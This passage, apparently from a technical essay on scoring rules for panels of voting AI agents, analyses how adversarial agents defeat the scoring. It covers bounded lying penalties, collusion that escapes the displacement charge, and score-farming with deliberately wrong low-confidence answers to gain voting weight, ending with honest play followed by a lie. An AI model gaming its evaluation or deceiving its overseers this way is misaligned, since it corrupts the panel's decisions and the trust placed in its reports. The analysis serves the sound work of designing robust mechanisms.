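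An adversary's benefit may come from outside the system, for example if its owner sells the product that the panel recommends. The designer can't deduct a gain of unknown size, and the penalty for a lie is limited. In the A and B example, an adversary that knows B is wrong but states a confidence of 1.0 in it is charged 0.9 and loses 1 on its score. If a victory for B is worth more than 1.9 to the owner, lying is still worthwhile. The logarithmic score has no such limit in theory, but a designer can take away no more than the agent has. If agents are rewarded in voting weight, an adversary may be willing to lose all of it on one question.

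Several adversaries can also avoid the displacement charge by acting together. If three of them each state a confidence of 1.0 for B against a total of 1.4 for A, B would still win if any one of them were removed, so none is charged. Zhou and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

An adversary can also choose answers that improve its score. On a ten-option question, it can give a deliberately wrong answer and honestly state a confidence of 0.01. Its Brier loss is 0.0001, while an honest, calibrated agent that is right 70% of the time expects to lose 0.21. If the designer bases voting weights on these scores, the adversary looks like the best agent on the panel and can use its high weight later on a question it cares about.

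Scoring the probabilities that an agent gives to all the options prevents this. If the adversary spreads its remaining 0.99 evenly over the other nine options, it gives the right one only 0.11 and scores badly. To score well, it would have to give the right answer a high probability, which would help the linear pool. It could still answer honestly for a hundred questions and lie on the next.
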